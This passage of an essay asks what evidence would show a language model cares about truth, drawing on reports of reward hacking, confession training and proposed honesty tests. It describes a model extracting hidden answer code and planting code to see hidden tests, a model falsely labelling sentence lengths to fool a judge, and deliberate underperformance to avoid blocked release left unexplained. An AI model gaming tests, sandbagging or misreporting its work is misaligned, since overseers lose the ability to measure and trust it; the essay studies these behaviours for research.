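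A lack of response to real stakes also wouldn't show indifference to truth. The Nairobi students barely improved when they stood to gain a month's income, because most of them didn't know how to solve the problems. Threats would make no difference to a system that wanted nothing, but they would also make no difference to one that wanted the right answer for its own sake, because it would already be trying as hard as it could.

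Telling models what kind of mistake to avoid may work better. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), prompts that strongly emphasised misconceptions raised the scores of all six models tested on it. The models could therefore avoid some false answers that they otherwise gave, and a single truthfulness score partly measures the wording of the prompt. However, prompts that emphasised bias made all six models do worse on a test of social bias, by between 2 and 22 percentage points.

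### When a model cheats on the test

More recent evidence comes from reward hacking. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

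METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see.

The estimate of its ability depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI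 to approve its report, but it says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.)

OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes instances of cheating on tasks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

A model can cheat in this way without being careless about facts in general. To extract the hidden code, the model had to find out where it was and how to reach it, and the answer it gave may have been accurate even though it hadn't worked out the problem. Someone who wanted only to know the answer could do the same. A mathematician stuck on a problem may look up the solution because she is desperate to know it. But if she cared about getting things right, she wouldn't let others believe she had proved it herself when they were relying on this to judge a method. Cheating is therefore better evidence about a model's honesty and its respect for the task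 than about whether it wants to know things.

Cheating on a test doesn't establish that a model seeks reward. A model receives no reward during an outside evaluation such as METR's. It may cheat there because it believes that a grader is watching or because training has made cheating a habit. Such habits can spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. If training can spread a disregard for what a task is meant to achieve, it might also spread a habit of honesty, which OpenAI has tried to teach separately.

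### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

In OpenAI's method, a model finishes a task and then gives a second answer, called a confession. The confession lists what a good first answer should have achieved and states whether the model's answer achieved it. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating or any other failure does not reduce the reward for the first answer.

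Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect confessions to work even with a judge that a model can fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. A model that maximises its score will use the trick. If it then denies doing so, it has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But describing the trick is easy, and so is checking the description. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing scores better than denying.

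In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words, such as 12 and 18 in turn. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, eventually nearing 100%. In one confession, the model correctly reported that its labelled sentences did not have the right number of words.

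Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after training, using kinds of tests that the training had not included. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say its misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. An exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, which told the model that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. In many of the apparent failures to confess on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

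According to OpenAI's first account of the method, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it didn't confess was higher. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

These results show that training can make a model much more open about its mistakes without giving it anything to fear. But OpenAI designed the method to make honesty the easiest way to get the second reward, so we would expect even a system that wanted only reward to confess honestly. Similarly, an employee has not shown much concern for the truth if she reports her false expenses during an amnesty that lets her keep the money and pays her a bonus for reporting them. Barak and colleagues also found that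 models were more likely to miss failures caused by confusion than intentional ones. Caring about truth involves looking for mistakes one hasn't noticed, which a system can't confess.

### What care about truth would look like

A better test would look for behaviour that approval and reward don't already explain, such as correcting a mistake when nobody is checking. A researcher could have a model write a long report, arrange for it to make an early error that affects nothing later, and see whether it goes back to fix the error. Evidence from ordinary conversations is weak. In an informal comparison, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* found that ChatGPT usually adjusted its answers or admitted a slip, while DeepSeek often repeated its mistake. But these tests included factual corrections from the user, so someone was checking. A model that gives in to any objection would also appear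 good at admitting mistakes, so a fair test would challenge its correct answers too.

It is also hard to convince a model that nobody is checking. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

Giving up reward to avoid a falsehood would be stronger evidence. The confessions don't test this, because the model loses nothing by admitting a fault. The promise experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer, and it suggests that further training made o3 less willing to give up expected reward. But it tested whether the model would keep its word. To test whether a model cares about truth, researchers could train it to believe that the grader marks a certain false answer as correct, then vary how many points it would lose by giving the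 true one. They could then learn how much reward the model will give up. Even a model that gave up a great deal might be protecting another aim, such as a reputation for honesty that would help it later.

Someone who cares about truth also looks for evidence against her own view. Researchers could let a model reach a conclusion, tell it that its answer is final and already marked, and then offer it two documents, one likely to support the conclusion and one that could refute it. A model that aimed only for a good mark would have no reason to read either. Asking a model to reason for longer is a different test, because a model can use reasoning to persuade as well as to inquire. When Liang and colleagues told models to think before answering, the models used more empty rhetoric and more paltering (misleading with true statements).

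This evidence would be stronger if it came from settings unlike those used in training. A model that corrects itself only in the kind of report where its trainers rewarded corrections may have learned a routine. OpenAI's confessions improved in most of the unfamiliar tests, so the model learned something broader than one routine. But those tests still asked for a confession in the usual format. Barak and colleagues say that a model may answer honestly about what we ask while leaving out what we didn't know to ask.

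Even together, these behaviours would not settle what a model wants. A model that suspected someone was always watching could produce them all to win approval, and a model trained on enough biographies of scientists could imitate them without wanting anything. The combination would still be informative, because each behaviour makes some other explanation less likely. If a model corrects errors no user has noticed, it isn't just deferring to users, and if it also gives up points to answer truthfully, it isn't just collecting points. We judge people in much the same way, though we can also rely on their being built like us.

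The behaviours would be even weaker evidence about experience. The Stoic astronomer would show all of them without feeling distress at his errors. If a machine showed them too, we would have good evidence that it persistently pursued the truth, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything when it was wrong.
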